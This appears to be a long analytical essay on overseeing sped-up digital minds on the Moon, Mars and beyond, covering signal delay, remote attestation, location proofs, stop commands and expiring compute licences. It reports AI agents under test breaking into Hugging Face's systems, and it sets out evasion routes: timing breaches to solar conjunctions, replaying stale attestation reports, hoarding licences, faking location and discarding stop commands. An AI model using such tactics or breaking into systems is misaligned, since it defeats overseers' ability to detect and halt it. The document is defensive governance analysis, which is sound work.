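How much a fast overseer shortens the delay depends on the distance. For the Moon, an overseer that thinks for an hour at 1,000 times human speed cuts the delay from 2.7 years to under two hours, and its thinking still takes slightly longer than the signal. Light becomes the main delay there if such an overseer can decide within 43 subjective minutes, or within a subjective month if it and the minds both run a million times faster than people. At Mars, the fast overseer could think for a whole subjective day, and this would make up only 5% of the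 response time. At Neptune, it would cut the delay by three-quarters compared with a human who takes a day, but the minds would still have nearly a subjective year before a response arrived.

A case from July 2026, in which light delay was negligible, gives an idea of how long a real institution might need to notice and respond to a problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. The break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate on 19 July, and they began stopping the tests. On 20 July they connected their own agents to the attack, and OpenAI made this public the next day.

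T, the time from the start of the attack to the discovery of its source, was nine days. For minds with a speedup of 1,000, nine days is almost 25 years. Distance alone would cause a nine-day round-trip delay only if the minds were 4.5 light-days away, 4.5 times as far as Voyager 1 is now.

Eight of the nine days passed before the alert that led staff to investigate, and they then needed about a day to make the connection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had already raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call judged that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. That alert arrived in good time, but staff misjudged it. Counted from 27 June, T was 23 days, or 63 subjective years at a speedup of 1,000.

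One case can't settle what T would be for a treaty body watching a lunar computing centre. An inspector who knows exactly what to look for, such as a number above 10,000, should notice a problem sooner than OpenAI, which wasn't checking its agents against an agreed list of rules. But OpenAI owned the machines, had its own security staff on duty and could stop the tests without asking permission. A body that needed several governments to agree could easily be slower. The hour assumed for the duty officer and committee in the lunar example now looks optimistic, and a day looks more like a good result than a typical one.

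### What a population does before the order arrives

The subjective response time says how long one mind has. For N minds, the total thinking done before an order can arrive is

N × s × (2d/c + T)

If the overseer responds instantly (T = 0), a million minds on Mars with a speedup of 100 do about 5,400 years of thinking in one average round trip. That is roughly what 24,000 people do in a year of full-time work. If the overseer takes a day, the total rises to about 280,000 years.

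Totals like these are easy to misread. The 5,400 years consist of two subjective days from each of a million minds. A million people with two days could search an enormous body of software for faults or hold an election, but they couldn't do anything that needs one person to study a subject for ten years and then build on that knowledge. A hundred minds with a speedup of a million would do the same 5,400 years of thinking in the same 28 minutes, but each would have 54 years to itself. Overseers who set a limit on N × s would treat these two populations as equal, though for some purposes they aren't.

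A mind's output also depends on steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten. The software change in the earlier example needs eight hours of human thought and a ten-minute test. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind that makes such changes one after another finishes none in the 2.56 seconds of a lunar round trip, two in an average Mars round trip, and eight in a round trip to Jupiter. If the overseer on Earth needs a day, the mind finishes about 140, whether it is on the Moon or on Mars. For work with a physical or computational bottleneck, light delay inside the solar system is therefore much less alarming than it looks from the subjective years in the first table, while the overseer's delay is about as alarming as it looks.

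Copying is different because its pace depends on the hardware. If each copy takes about two minutes, none can be finished during a lunar round trip. During an average Mars round trip, one unauthorised copy could double 14 times and become more than 16,000. In the hour a committee might take to decide, it could in principle double 30 times and pass a billion, but the machines would be full long before that.

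A human overseer enforcing a cap on the number of minds therefore has to assume that any idle hardware will be full by the time an order arrives, even at the Moon. The overseer can still influence how much idle hardware there is, though some of it may have an innocent purpose. Henson suggested that a community should keep about a tenth of its "brains" empty so that people could move next to whoever they wanted to talk to. If a centre with 10,000 minds kept that share empty, about 1,100 extra minds could be running within minutes.

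### When the link is down

All of these figures are for a signal that can be sent immediately. Often no link is available, and the wait for one adds to the response time.

The same side of the Moon always faces Earth, so a computing centre on the far side would have no direct radio link to Earth. A craft that passes behind the Moon also loses contact. NASA planned for a 40-minute loss of signal when Artemis II carried four astronauts round the Moon in April 2026. A mind aboard with a speedup of 1,000 would have experienced that as four weeks of silence. A centre in low lunar orbit could be out of contact for about 45 minutes of every two-hour orbit, depending on the orbit's tilt. Relay satellites solve this problem, and one parked about 65,000 km beyond the Moon, in view of both Earth and the far side, would add less than a second to the round trip.

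Communication with Mars is interrupted for longer, and a relay is harder to arrange. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an event called solar conjunction. Hot, ionised gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can then corrupt radio signals, and a damaged command might make a spacecraft do something unexpected. NASA (2023) therefore announced that it would send no commands to its Mars missions from 11 to 25 November of that year. The craft could still send health reports to Earth for most of that period, and the agency expected complete silence for only the two days when Mars was behind the Sun's disc. An overseer in this situation could watch for nearly two weeks but could not give an order. At a speedup of 1,000, those two weeks would be 38 subjective years for the mind being overseen.

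The next conjunction was worse, with NASA expecting no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 until 16 January 2026. Those 18 days equal 49 years at a speedup of 1,000. The agency had heard nothing from its MAVEN orbiter since 6 December. Engineers had sent recovery commands and used a camera on the Curiosity rover to look for it, without success, and the conjunction forced them to pause the search. Someone overseeing minds on Mars could face the same coincidence, and would be unable to tell for nearly three weeks whether a silent machine had broken down or its occupants had stopped answering.

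Part of NASA's caution wouldn't apply to a stop order. If the order carries a digital signature, the receiving machine can reject a damaged copy, so the overseer could keep repeating it until one arrived intact. A relay could also send signals round the Sun. If it shared Earth's orbit, a sixth of the way round from Earth, a signal would travel about 3.2 AU to reach Mars at conjunction instead of 2.5 AU by the direct route, which would add 11 minutes to the round trip. At a speedup of 1,000, that is about eight subjective days of extra delay, but it would avoid decades of silence.

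Missions may also have to wait for an antenna on the ground before they can send commands or receive data. NASA talks to distant spacecraft through its Deep Space Network, a set of large dishes in California, Spain and Australia that missions have to share. In a 2023 audit, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found the antennas working at capacity, with demand exceeding supply by as much as 40% at times. Crewed flights make the wait longer. The uncrewed test flight before Artemis II used more than 900 hours of the network's time over 25 days, according to NASA OIG, equivalent to one and a half antennas working round the clock. The auditors expected demand to grow tenfold by about 2030.

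The network is also short of a large dish after an accident to the 70-metre antenna at Goldstone, in California. NASA reported in June 2026 that the network's 13 other antennas were supporting more than 40 missions and that no mission had lost coverage. A scheduling team divides antenna time among the missions. An overseer of digital minds could not sensibly wait its turn, because at the middle speedup the minds would experience 1,000 hours for every hour of waiting. It would need its own antennas at three or more sites around the world so that at least one always faced the right way. Unlike the light delay, this problem could be solved with money, but the overseer would have to solve it before the minds were launched.

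Conjunctions interrupt the link with Mars for 18 days every 26 months, and astronomers can predict their dates decades ahead. Minds that meant to break a rule would therefore start on the day the link went down, with the full 18 days ahead of them. A breach at a random time would have about a one in 43 chance of falling in an interruption, so conjunctions would add only about five hours to the average response time.

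## Checking what a distant computer is running

To enforce a cap of 10,000 minds, an overseer has to know how many are running. The operators of a distant computing centre may have reasons to lie about the number. Remote attestation lets the overseer rely on hardware instead of the operators' word. A security chip in each computer signs a report on the software the computer has loaded, and nobody can forge the signature without the chip's secret key. Phones, laptops and servers on Earth already do this. The technique still works at a distance, but every report is out of date by the time it arrives.

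### From start-up to signed report

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues divide the work of checking a remote computer into roles. The attester is the computer being checked. It produces evidence, a signed set of statements about its own hardware and software. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, for example by deciding whether to let a laptop onto a company network. For a cap on digital minds, the attester would be a computer on the Moon or Mars, the verifier a technical office on Earth, and the relying party the overseer, who decides whether someone has broken the agreement. One institution on Earth could be both verifier and overseer.

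The process begins when the computer starts. It first runs a small program from read-only memory, which the operators can't change. Before starting the next program, this one takes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that would come out differently if even one bit of the program had changed. The second program does the same to the third, and so on up to the software that runs the minds. Each hash goes to the security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines it with what it already holds:

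new value = H(old value, new measurement)

Here H is the hash function. The final value depends on every program that loaded and on the order in which they loaded. A doctored program can't remove its own fingerprint, because the chip recorded it before the program started.

The chip then signs this value, and the computer sends it to the verifier. The verifier needs a list of hashes of approved software and a list of keys it trusts, usually because the manufacturer has vouched that each key is inside a genuine chip. A centre may contain thousands of computers, but they don't all need a link to Earth, because one can collect the others' evidence and send it on, as the main card in a large network router can do for the other cards.

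The list of approved software doesn't work for a mind that learns. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) explains that the verifier has to know which states of the machine's memory are acceptable. Nobody could list those states for a mind whose memory changes with every experience. Attestation therefore can't show what a mind intends or whether it has changed its views, but it can show that the computer is running an approved launcher, a program that starts minds, counts them and won't start more than 10,000. If the launcher has no faults, that is enough to enforce the cap on that computer.

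### Proving that a report is recent

A genuine signature doesn't prove that a report is new. Operators could save an honest report, break the rules, and then resend that report every day. Birkholz and colleagues describe three defences, and distance affects each differently.

One way to show that a report is recent is a random challenge. The verifier sends an unpredictable number, known as a nonce, and the chip signs it together with the report. A report signed earlier can't contain that number. The distant machine needs no clock, but every check takes a full round trip.

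Synchronised clocks halve the delay, because the computer can send reports at regular intervals without waiting for a request. The chip adds the time to each report, and the evidence takes only one light time to reach Earth. But the operators must be unable to adjust the clock. If they could set it a day ahead, they could prepare a day of accurate reports in advance, then run whatever they liked while those reports went out on schedule. Birkholz and colleagues note that many of the protected areas in today's chips have no clock of their own and can't rely on the one outside.

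With epoch identifiers, only the broadcaster needs a clock. It sends a new identifier to every attester and verifier at regular intervals, and each attester puts the latest one in its report. One broadcast serves thousands of computers, and the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate number for each. If the broadcaster is on Earth, the identifier still has to travel out and back, as a challenge does, but nobody has to wait for it to return because the broadcaster keeps sending new ones.

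Suppose Mars is 12.5 light-minutes away, somewhat closer than average, and the minds there have a speedup of 1,000. The next table gives the delays in subjective time.

| Method | Earth's wait after deciding to check | Age of the report on arrival | Oldest the report could be | What Earth must trust, besides the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random challenge | 17.4 days | 8.7 days | 17.4 days | Nothing |
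| Synchronised clocks | None | 8.7 days | 8.7 days, plus any clock error | The chip's clock |
| Epoch identifiers from Earth | None | 8.7 days | 17.4 days, plus one interval | The broadcaster |

In a challenge, the verifier sends the chip an unpredictable number to include in a signed report. If the report arrives 25 minutes later, the verifier knows only that the chip signed it during those 25 minutes. If the chip is on Mars, 12.5 light-minutes away, the number and the report each took 12.5 minutes to travel, so the report is 12.5 minutes old. A chip closer to Earth could have signed sooner and waited to reply, which would make the report older.

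The best arrangement for Mars is probably one that Birkholz and colleagues describe as a hybrid, in which a single challenge measures the distant clock's error and all later reports rely on the clock. The known distance makes the measurement precise. Suppose Mars is 12.5 light-minutes away. If a challenge leaves Earth at 12:00 and the signed reply arrives at 12:25, the chip must have signed it at 12:12:30, because neither signal could have travelled faster than light. If the operators hold the reply back for a minute, it arrives at 12:26, and the verifier knows the signing time only to within a minute and can ask again. Repeating the challenge occasionally would catch a clock that drifts.

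Verifiers also have to adjust their limit on the age of evidence as the planets move. An honest machine needs 44 minutes to answer a challenge when Mars is farthest away, but only six when Mars is nearest. If the limit stayed at 44 minutes, then at the nearest distance the operators would have 38 spare minutes, or 26 subjective days, to hold back a report or do something else before they answered. With a fixed limit of six minutes, verifiers would reject every honest report most of the time.

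### What happened after the signature

Evidence describes the computer only at the moment of signing, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the computer's state might change immediately afterwards. If the operators on Mars started 5,000 extra minds one second after a report, those minds would have more than eight subjective days to work before the report reached Earth, and the verifier would find nothing wrong in it.

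The measurement can also be much older than the signature. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer that measures itself at start-up and stores the values until it has a network connection. When a challenge arrives, the chip signs the old measurement, so the random number in the challenge proves only that the signature is new. To keep the evidence current, the computer has to measure its software repeatedly while it runs.

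Suppose the computer measures what it is running once a second and writes the result to a log. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an entry later breaks the chain from that point on. The chip signs the latest entry and the computer sends it to Earth. For a mind with a speedup of 1,000, the gap between entries is 17 subjective minutes. With only one measurement a minute, the gap would be 17 subjective hours, long enough to start extra minds from storage, have them do nearly two days of office work and stop them again. The launcher can close this loophole by also logging every start before it happens.

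A log is most useful after a long silence. At the end of an 18-day solar conjunction, people on Earth would receive about 1.6 million entries, one per second, and could check every link. If the operators had broken the cap on the second day, they would see it in the log, but the extra minds would have run for 16 days, or 44 subjective years. More frequent entries would shorten the gap between measurements but not the signal's travel time to Earth.

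A device's silence is hard to interpret. According to Banks and colleagues, most attestation protocols treat a device that doesn't answer as compromised. That does little harm with a factory sensor, but on Mars it would mean declaring every computer on the planet compromised every 26 months. An expiring licence is one more sensible way to handle a missing reply.

### Stale evidence and late decisions

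When a check fails, the overseer needs to know whether someone tampered with the machine, the evidence was too old, or the decision came too late to help. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, built a system that distinguishes these cases. They tested it on a problem on Earth, in which an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks a roadside computer for a green light. The system gives permission only if the roadside computer's software is intact, the evidence for that is recent enough, and the decision comes before the vehicle arrives. Otherwise it refuses and gives the reason.

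The researchers simulated the vehicle and the junction but used a real roadside computer with a TPM and a real microcontroller as the vehicle's radio unit. They timed 50 requests, which took 0.42 seconds on average and 0.62 seconds at worst. From these times they calculated what would happen in 60 combinations of four distances from the junction, three speeds and five ages of evidence. A combination passed if at least 95% of the measured times met all the conditions.

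With new evidence every two seconds, 46 of the 60 situations passed (77%). With new evidence every ten seconds, the longest gap the verifier tolerated, only 24 passed (40%). Every failure came from stale evidence. When Nikou and colleagues kept the two-second interval but multiplied all the measured times by five, 27 situations passed. Lengthening the interval to ten seconds, which takes only a change of setting, therefore caused slightly more failures than making the whole decision five times slower.

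They also derived a formula for the shortest distance at which a vehicle can make its request:

d = v × (L + A)

Here v is the vehicle's speed, L is the time within which 95% of requests are decided (0.56 seconds), and A is the age of the evidence when the request arrives. At 110 km/h, the vehicle can make its request from 17 metres away if the evidence is new, but it needs 78 metres if the evidence is two seconds old and 323 metres if it is ten seconds old.

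This was a pilot study at one simulated junction, and the researchers calculated the age of the evidence because their verifier recorded it only to the nearest second. The absence of late decisions also does not show that decisions are usually on time. Even the slowest measured request would have been in time in the tightest situation. The researchers had also set the age limit for evidence equal to the time before the vehicle arrived. Because evidence that exists before a request is always older than the request, any late decision would also have rested on evidence that was too old, and the system would have recorded it as "stale" rather than late.

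An overseer could easily make the same choice by accident. Suppose it gives itself an hour to act on each report from Mars and treats evidence more than 45 minutes old as stale. Whenever its committee took more than an hour, the record would list the cause as stale evidence, and engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault in the reporting system. Slow decisions will show up in the record only if the age limit is longer than the time allowed for a decision.

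The interval between reports matters about as much on the Moon as it did at the junction. With a new report every ten seconds, the latest one to reach Earth would be up to 11 seconds old, or three subjective hours at a speedup of 1,000. An interval of two seconds would cut this to 55 subjective minutes. On Mars the same change would make evidence only about 1% newer, because almost all of its age is travel time.

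### A missing check in a working verifier

All these calculations assume that the verifier checks the age of the evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found a verifier that didn't. Project Veraison is open-source software that serves as a model for verifiers of the kind Birkholz and colleagues describe. Sokolov wanted to use it to check records of what AI agents had done. He produced reports on a software imitation of a TPM and sent them to Veraison. It accepted a fresh, unaltered report and rejected two that he had altered, one by changing the agent's result and the other by changing a single byte. But it accepted an old report that he resent in answer to a new challenge.

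The fault was easy to miss because Veraison generated a random number for every session and copied it into its verdict, which made it look as if the number had been checked. But the part of the program that judged this type of report never compared that number with the one inside the report. Sokolov then read the code for five types of evidence and found that the comparison was missing for both types that used a TPM and present for the other three. He ran only one of the five, so the findings for the other four are based only on reading the code.

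His repair has two parts. One line of code makes the number in the report available for comparison, and a short rule rejects the report if the numbers differ. With both in place, Veraison accepted a report in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a later one. He told the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor submitted a patch that includes the first part and tests for repeated reports, but not the rule, and a maintainer approved it.

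Twelve days was a quick response for a volunteer project, but it would be 33 years for minds with a speedup of 1,000. Anyone can read Veraison's code, and fast minds would have plenty of time to look for the next fault. But the verifier runs on Earth, so the overseer's engineers can repair it without sending anything to Mars or asking the operators for permission. They should also test it regularly with reports that it ought to reject, since valid reports would never have revealed this fault.

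### Proving where a computer is

A signature identifies the chip that made it but doesn't show where the chip is. Location matters if different places have different rules. An agreement might set a strict limit on the number of minds near Earth and allow many more on Mars. Operators could then gain by running minds near Earth, close to customers, and claiming that the minds were on Mars.

Signal timing can set an upper limit on a machine's distance. If a reply arrives a time t after the query is sent, the machine that sent it is no farther away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Fujii points out in *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* that interference with the signal can make a device seem farther away than it is but never closer. A machine on Mars therefore can't pass for one on the Moon, because its reply can't arrive within the 2.6 seconds that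 a reply from the Moon takes. But a machine on the Moon can pass for one on Mars by waiting 24 minutes and 57 seconds before it answers. A 25-minute reply shows only that the machine is within 12.5 light-minutes of Earth, and it could be on Earth. A reply from the direction of Mars doesn't prove the machine is there, since a relay could pass on a signature made somewhere else.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) shows how much locating a chip by signal timing depends on having probes nearby. Alpay and Alpay rented AI chips from cloud providers and timed signals to them from probes, which were computers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so each reply time put the chip within a circle around the probe. In one test with 30 probes, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and timing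 alone couldn't distinguish Sofia, where the provider said the machine was, from Reykjavik. In another test, which used 169 probes, the nearest got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 km of it. Together the probes placed the chip within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The researchers had to discard one probe's physically impossible result, which was most likely caused by an error in the probe's registered location.

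For a computer on Mars, the equivalent of that nearby probe is a trusted station on Mars or in orbit around it. A reply within two milliseconds would prove that the computer was no more than 300 km from the station. Finding its exact position takes more stations, surrounding it. Fujii explains why with a flat map that has a station at each corner of a triangle. A device inside the triangle can't move to another point inside it without getting closer to at least one corner. A cheating device can only make distances look longer, so it can't fake such a move. In three dimensions, four stations have to form a tetrahedron around the device. Stations on Earth are at most 12,700 km apart, and Mars in this example is 225 million km away, so they can't surround it.

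Fujii's own method doesn't require the device to reply, which removes the uncertainty about how long it takes to answer. Trusted stations broadcast signed messages giving the time and their positions, and a sealed module inside the device works out its location from the arrival times. The module needs a very accurate, tamper-proof clock, because a clock error of one microsecond shifts a calculated distance by 300 metres. A computer that already had such a clock to date its attestation reports could use it for this too.

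A machine might also forward the station's question to another machine close enough to answer in time. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this with a second kind of fingerprint, based on tiny differences in how quickly the parts of a chip can reach its memory. These differences stayed stable through a six-hour test under full load, and a simple classifier told two chips apart without error. The two chips were different models, though. For chips of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work by others. They also concede that an operator could refuse to run the test.

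Software-based attestation, a check suited to cheap devices with no security chip, also needs tight timing. The verifier asks a device to run a calculation over its own memory and sets a strict time limit for the answer, because altered software would take slightly longer. Banks and colleagues note that such methods often assume the device gets no help from other machines and is only one network hop from the verifier. A computer in a centre on Mars could get help from thousands of others. A single lost message would also add 25 minutes, so the verifier would have to treat each loss as cheating or give the machine another 17 subjective days to answer. A station next to the centre could set its limit in milliseconds.

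### Hardware that is hard to reach

Attestation fails if someone opens the security chip and copies its key. Banks and colleagues report that most designs ignore such attacks because they are so hard to prevent once an attacker has the device. Michalevsky and Winetraub (2017), in *SpaceTEE*, propose keeping the device out of attackers' reach by running sensitive computing, such as issuing the certificates that identify websites, on small satellites in low Earth orbit. They argue that countries have shown they can destroy a satellite but not that they can capture one, and that a destroyed satellite reveals no secrets. The North American Aerospace Defense Command also tracks objects as small as a baseball, so the owner could see another craft approaching and stop trusting the satellite.

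An attacker's best chance would come before launch. Michalevsky and Winetraub suggest wrapping the computer in tape and measuring how the satellite's mass is distributed, which affects how it spins. Observers on the ground can then measure its spin in orbit to check whether anyone has added or changed parts, though the researchers say the method needs further study. The satellite creates its secret key only after launch, so nobody on the ground ever has it. It also keeps broadcasting a short digest of everything it has signed, which anyone can compare with a public log. A distant computing centre could do the same with its log of started minds, so that anyone, not just the official verifier, could notice a mismatch.

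Michalevsky and Winetraub estimated the cost at about $170,000 per satellite, or $95,000 per device if two devices shared a satellite. This is more than the $50,000 that some well-protected devices cost on the ground, but they considered it comparable to the cost of devices in the highest security class, which only 13 of 332 certified products had reached.

Michalevsky and Winetraub's argument is convincing when the attacker is on Earth and the device is in low orbit, though they expect the protection to weaken as space travel gets cheaper. The argument is much weaker for a population of minds with its own robots and spacecraft. To them the computers would be the most accessible objects in space, and no network of radars watches the sky around Mars. An overseer could still put the most important keys on separate satellites, away from the centre, and treat any approach as a violation. That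 would need a trusted observer nearby, because news of an approach to a satellite at Mars would take 12.5 minutes to reach Earth.

### Chips that nobody registered

Attestation covers only the computers that report. A centre on the Moon could pass every signature and freshness check for the 10,000 minds on its registered chips while running 5,000 more on chips unknown to the verifier.

Governments face a version of this problem with AI chips on Earth. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the United States could check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. To confirm that the right chips are at a site, inspectors need a record of which chips should be there, but the American export agency's existing records mostly add up past shipments without showing what each site now holds. Inspectors can also be misled during a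 visit. In a 2026 indictment described in the paper, prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had illegally shipped servers to China and set up replicas that didn't work, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find.

Attestation would have exposed those replicas, because a dummy server can't sign anything. But it couldn't have located the real servers if their new owners kept them off the network. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing-based location checks as highly effective, but these checks give little information about chips in transit or in storage. A chip sent to Mars would be in transit for months, and its operators could then claim it had broken on the way.

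The overseer's best opportunity is therefore on Earth, before launch. It could record the key of every chip that leaves and trust only those keys, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as a narrower and often safer choice than trusting everything a manufacturer makes. It could also limit the number of spare chips. If the hardware can run only the 10,000 registered minds at the agreed speed, it has no capacity left for unregistered ones. Once a factory on the Moon or Mars can make its own chips, the register will include only the new chips that the factory's owners choose to report.

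## Being able to stop distant minds

Suppose a report from Mars shows 15,000 minds running where the agreement allows 10,000, and the overseer decides to halt them. It can send a stop command or, if the machines run on expiring licences, stop renewing the licences and wait for them to expire. The command works much sooner, but anyone who can block the signal can defeat it. Blocking the signal can't prevent a licence from expiring, because it blocks the renewals too.

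### Stop commands

At Mars's average distance, a stop command takes 14 minutes to arrive, which is about ten days for a mind with a speedup of 1,000. People on Earth learn whether it worked after another 14 minutes. No signal from Earth can arrive sooner, and the command works only if the link is up and the machine obeys.

Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, the treaty through which the International Telecommunication Union manages radio frequencies, already requires satellites to carry equipment that lets controllers end their transmissions immediately by remote command. The rule exists to prevent interference, so it covers only radio signals, and a satellite that stopped transmitting could keep computing. The equipment can also fail. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, and its transmitter stayed on as it drifted past other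 satellites. Intelsat regained control only in December, after the satellite had lost power and restarted.

Galaxy 15's failure was accidental, but operators who wanted their minds to keep running could disconnect the receiver on purpose. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) raises a similar problem with stolen AI chips on Earth, arguing that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. He therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which lets the chip work only if it has recently received permission.

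Operators might try to pass on the renewals and discard the stop commands. Earth could encrypt both and make them the same length, so that the operators could not tell them apart. The operators could still test each new batch of messages on a spare chip and withhold the rest if that chip halted. But once Earth decided to stop the chips, it would send only stop commands, so the other chips would get no renewals and would halt when their licences lapsed. A determined operator could therefore hold out for at most the length of a licence.

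### How long a licence must last

Suppose Earth issues a licence at regular intervals of P. The light time is D, the longest interruption of the link is G, and each licence is valid for a time L, counted from the moment of issue. In the worst case the link fails just before Earth sends the second licence, at time P. It returns at P + G, Earth sends a new licence at once, and the licence arrives at P + G + D. The machine runs without a break only if the first licence is still valid at that moment, so

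L ≥ P + D + G

A refusal to renew always takes effect within L. The machine keeps running for almost the whole of L if Earth decides just after issuing a licence, and for L − P if Earth decides just before issuing the next one.

In 2023, NASA paused commands to Mars for two weeks. With hourly licences and Mars at its farthest, L would have to be at least 14 days, one hour and 22 minutes to outlast that pause, or 38 subjective years at a speedup of 1,000. The 18-day pause two years later would have required 49 subjective years. The outage accounts for nearly all of this time in both cases. The light time adds only 15 subjective days, and the hourly interval another six weeks.

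A relay that sends signals round the Sun would lengthen the light time at conjunction to about 27 minutes, but it would reduce G to zero, so L would fall to 87 minutes, or 60 subjective days. Relays break, though, so the overseer would need some allowance for faults. An allowance of one day would bring L back up to 25 and a half hours, or 2.9 subjective years. At Neptune, where a signal can take 4.3 hours to arrive, the same allowance gives 29 hours, or 3.3 subjective years. A spare relay would therefore shorten the licence more than moving the minds from Neptune to Mars.

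Earth could instead issue short licences most of the time and a long one just before each conjunction. That limits the exposure to 18 days in every 26 months, but operators planning a breach would know when to begin. In either case the chip needs a trusted clock, because operators who could turn the clock back could keep a licence from expiring.

### Licences that count computation

A licence can also run out after a set amount of computation. The chip counts its own steps and stops when it has used up its allowance. This limits subjective time directly. A licence for W cycles lasts W/f seconds by the clock. The speedup is f/N, the clock rate divided by the cycles needed for one second of human thought, so in subjective time the licence lasts

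(f/N) × (W/f) = W/N

The clock rate cancels out. Operators who install faster chips get no more thinking from the licence and merely use it up sooner.

The subjective time a licence allows depends on N, the number of chip cycles a mind needs for each second of thought, and nobody knows N for a brain-like mind. The sample licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) allows one chip 10^15 cycles. For a mind that fits on one chip, that is 63 subjective years if N is 500,000, as Hanson estimates, and 158,000 years if N is 200, as Henson estimates. An overseer would have to measure N for the approved software and make the licences smaller whenever better software reduced it. If a mind is spread over many chips, the overseer would also have to add up their allowances.

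A computation budget makes extra copies less useful. If Earth allows enough computation for 10,000 minds to think for a subjective week, 15,000 minds will use it up in two-thirds of the time and do no more thinking in total. But, like any limit on total thinking, a budget won't stop operators from using it all on a few minds, which would get far ahead of everyone else.

A licence that limits computation also lets the minds survive an outage by slowing down, which would not help if the licence had a fixed expiry date. To run at a speedup of 1,000 through an 18-day silence, each mind needs an allowance of 49 subjective years. With an allowance of one subjective year, a mind would run out in under nine hours at that speed, but could last all 18 days at a speedup of about 20.

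The chip needs a meter that its owner can't falsify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists quantities that a licence could limit, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory. Modern AI chips already track many of these. Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them. Several meters would be harder to falsify than one, since the chip could compare their readings, but he notes that the owner would have to be penalised for a mismatch, for example by losing the rest of the licence. Under such a penalty, a faulty meter could accidentally halt a mind running on the chip.

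If a budget has no expiry date, operators can hoard it. They could run their chips at half speed for a year, save half a year's allowance and use it after Earth had stopped renewing. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. On Mars, each renewal would then have to wait for a signal to travel to Earth and back, unless Earth let the chips hold some licences in reserve.

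Putting both limits in the same licence is simpler. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for public control of AI agents, describes a signed licence with a budget and a time window, which halts the device when either runs out. A slow process away from the chip decides whether to renew the licence, while a fast process on the chip keeps count and needs no outside connection. This separation suits distant minds well because Earth can't take part in the fast process anyway. Since a chip can only measure quantities, the proposal leaves the people who sign the licence to judge whether anyone has done harm.

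### Chips that could enforce a licence

Petrie's 2024 design was the quickest to deploy. He wanted manufacturers to add licensing to existing AI chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Each licence is for one chip and has its own number. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the number so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the licensed cycles. Owners can load several licences in advance, so the chip doesn't need a reply from Earth when a licence is renewed.

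Short licences could quickly fill the chip's record of used numbers. Petrie suggests storing the record in one-time memory, which may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, and this limits how many licences a chip can accept in its lifetime. If it can accept 100 over five years, each licence has to last about 18 days, or 50 subjective years for a mind sped up 1,000 times. Petrie acknowledges that an owner with the right equipment might also defeat the design.

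Petrie's embedded off-switch of 2025 is much harder to defeat. It would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. A block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the overseer, who returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block then adds to its allowance, subtracts one for every operation it permits, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

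He designed this for chips on Earth, and distance makes renewal slow. Each licence answers a request from the chip, so each renewal takes a round trip. If a block waits for one licence before it requests the next, the interval P can't be shorter than 2D, and the shortest possible L becomes 3D + G. When Neptune is farthest from Earth, that is at least 13 hours, even with a perfect link.

Power cuts are the other problem. Switching a chip off resets its allowance to zero, and it then requests a licence with a new random number. If the power failed in a centre on Mars on the first day of a conjunction, every mind there would stay halted until the link returned, whatever the value of L. Petrie's approach to safety on Earth, licences that last for days, wouldn't help, because the power cut would erase them.

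A variant he sketches for other reasons might solve both problems. In it, the block replaces the random number with its own identity and a permanent counter. Earth would know the next counter value in advance, so it could send licences before the chip requested them, and the centre could store a few for a restart. But the operators could also hoard licences, so Earth would have to send as few as it safely could.

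Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce more complicated rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip and could count operations across many chips at once, which a budget for a whole centre would need. It would also keep accurate time, so it could enforce an expiry date. An agreed group of parties could update the rules later. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device could permanently disable the chip. That makes sense for a stolen chip, but a mind whose only copy was in the chip's memory would be lost, so a centre would need to keep copies elsewhere.

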